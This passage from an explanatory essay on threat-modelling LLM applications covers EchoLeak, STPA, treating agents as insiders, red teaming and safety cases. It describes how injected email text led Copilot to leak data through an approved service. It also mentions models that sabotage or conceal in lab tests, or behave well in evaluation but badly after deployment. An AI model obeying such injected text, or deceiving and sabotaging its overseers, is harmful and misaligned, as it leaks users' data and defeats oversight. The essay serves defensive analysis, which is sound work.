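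An analysis of individual parts would more easily have missed the connection between the first flow and the last, because Copilot was allowed to read the email, read the files and show the employee an answer. The approved domain was another weak point. A diagram of Copilot would probably show "approved Microsoft services" as trusted, although one of those services would fetch whatever address it received. Web security specialists call this flaw server-side request forgery, and an analyst who drew the Teams service as a separate process might have found it.

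In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Ravia of Aim Labs calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that it requires new kinds of protection, which his company sells. But he also compares it to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected data. This is the confused deputy problem, which has long been addressed by limiting what the privileged program will do for others.

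An analyst who treated Copilot as an untrusted process would have assumed that the outsider wrote its answer. Under that assumption, the answer should not have been able to trigger a request to any outside address, even through an approved service. This rule would have stopped the leak however the attacker worded the email, with the minor drawback that some answers would have lost outside images and links. The rule was harder to apply than it looks in hindsight, since a team could have adopted it and still overlooked the Teams service.

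Reddy and Gujral's table of defences supports this, with reservations. They mark separating outside content within the prompt as failing against the automatic leak, though they say in the text that such separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Most of the defences they mark as successful restrict outgoing requests. They mention "our tests" when describing the table but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table reflects only their reasoning.

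### Alternatives to working part by part

Four other approaches deal with some of the failures that a component analysis misses.

| Approach | What it takes in | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The people affected, what they could lose, and who or what controls each action | Unsafe actions, their causes and safety requirements |
| Insider view | The agent's access rights and records of its behaviour | Monitoring rules, limits and grounds for withdrawing access |
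| Red teaming | A working system and people who attack it | Demonstrated attacks |
| Safety case | Hazards, controls and test results | An argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use |

STPA comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a result of how people, software and equipment interact. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, applied here to the support assistant:

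1. Identify the losses and the hazards that lead to them. A customer loses money by missing a returns deadline, and the hazard is a reply that states the wrong deadline.
2. Draw the controls and the feedback. The support manager sets the policy, indexing updates what the assistant reads, and the assistant informs customers. Complaints are the manager's feedback.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, including actions that don't happen. Indexing doesn't run after the manager shortens the returns period.
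4. Work out how each could occur. Nothing tells the indexing software that the policy has changed, and nobody compares replies with the new policy.

The resulting requirement is to rebuild the index after every policy change and to check any returns period in a reply against the current policy. STRIDE would probably not produce this requirement, because no attacker is involved.

Doshi and colleagues use STPA to write rules that software can enforce. For the calendar agent, one rule is that an email must exclude event details that are private to its recipient, and another is that each change to an event must lead to one email to every attendee. They tested the rules on a simplified model of the system in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule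 meetings. The researchers haven't yet built the software that would enforce the rules. The result also depends on correct labels, because the rules would let the agent share a private appointment wrongly marked as public.

Rismani and colleagues tested STPA on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators for storyboards. They concluded that its steps work for AI with some adaptation, but they had no comparison group using another method. STPA can also be slow. For the insulin system alone, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

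### The agent as an insider

Some organisations start by assuming that their agents are insider threats, according to Bishop Fox. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They define an insider risk as authorised access combined with harmful actions, whether or not anyone intended the harm, so the definition covers mistakes as well as hijacked agents. They recommend testing each agent in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and having controls that limit the damage if these fail. The retailer could suspend the payment key automatically when refunds rise sharply, as it might suspend an employee's account.

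The evidence consists mostly of laboratory tests in which models took actions such as sabotage or concealment. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment. They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which goes too far. The threat of prison may deter an employee but probably won't deter a model. Copies of one model can also all make the same mistake at once, which employees rarely do. But a company can run thousands of tests on a model before giving it access.

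*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves well in every evaluation but badly after deployment because its training gave it the wrong goal. The survey argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition and doesn't show how common such agents are, but it is a good reason to keep monitoring after release.

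### Red teaming and safety cases

Red teaming, in which people attack a system as an adversary would, has the best record of finding real flaws. Outside researchers found EchoLeak, and adaptive attackers got past all twelve of the published defences described earlier. But a failed attack proves little, and as Dongol notes, benchmarks of known attacks can't show that no attack succeeds. Red teaming also needs a working system, so it often finds design flaws when they are expensive to fix.

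Its findings are more useful if the team adds them to the threat model as paths through the diagram. The team could record the February 2024 report as "text from an outside email reaches an outside server through Copilot's answer". That entry would lead an analyst to check every feature of an answer that can cause an outside request, including images, which an analyst could miss if the entry mentioned only clickable links. Reddy and Gujral recommend testing each new data source before and after release and turning every successful attack into a permanent test.

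A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The retailer might claim that the assistant never refunds an item that hasn't been returned, and support this with the tool runner's code, the warehouse records and the results of attacks on both. Writing the argument down makes its assumptions easier to challenge. For example, a reviewer might ask whether someone with a stolen staff account could change the warehouse records.

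There is little evidence on how well safety cases work for LLM applications. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from a published sketch of an AI safety case and derived a list of unsafe actions. This suggests that a safety case needs to be supported by a systematic hazard analysis.

Claims about the model's own output are harder to support because they rest on sampling. If the assistant gives no wrong returns period in 3,000 independent test emails, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, provided that real emails resemble the test emails. With 2,000 replies a day, that could still mean two wrong answers daily.
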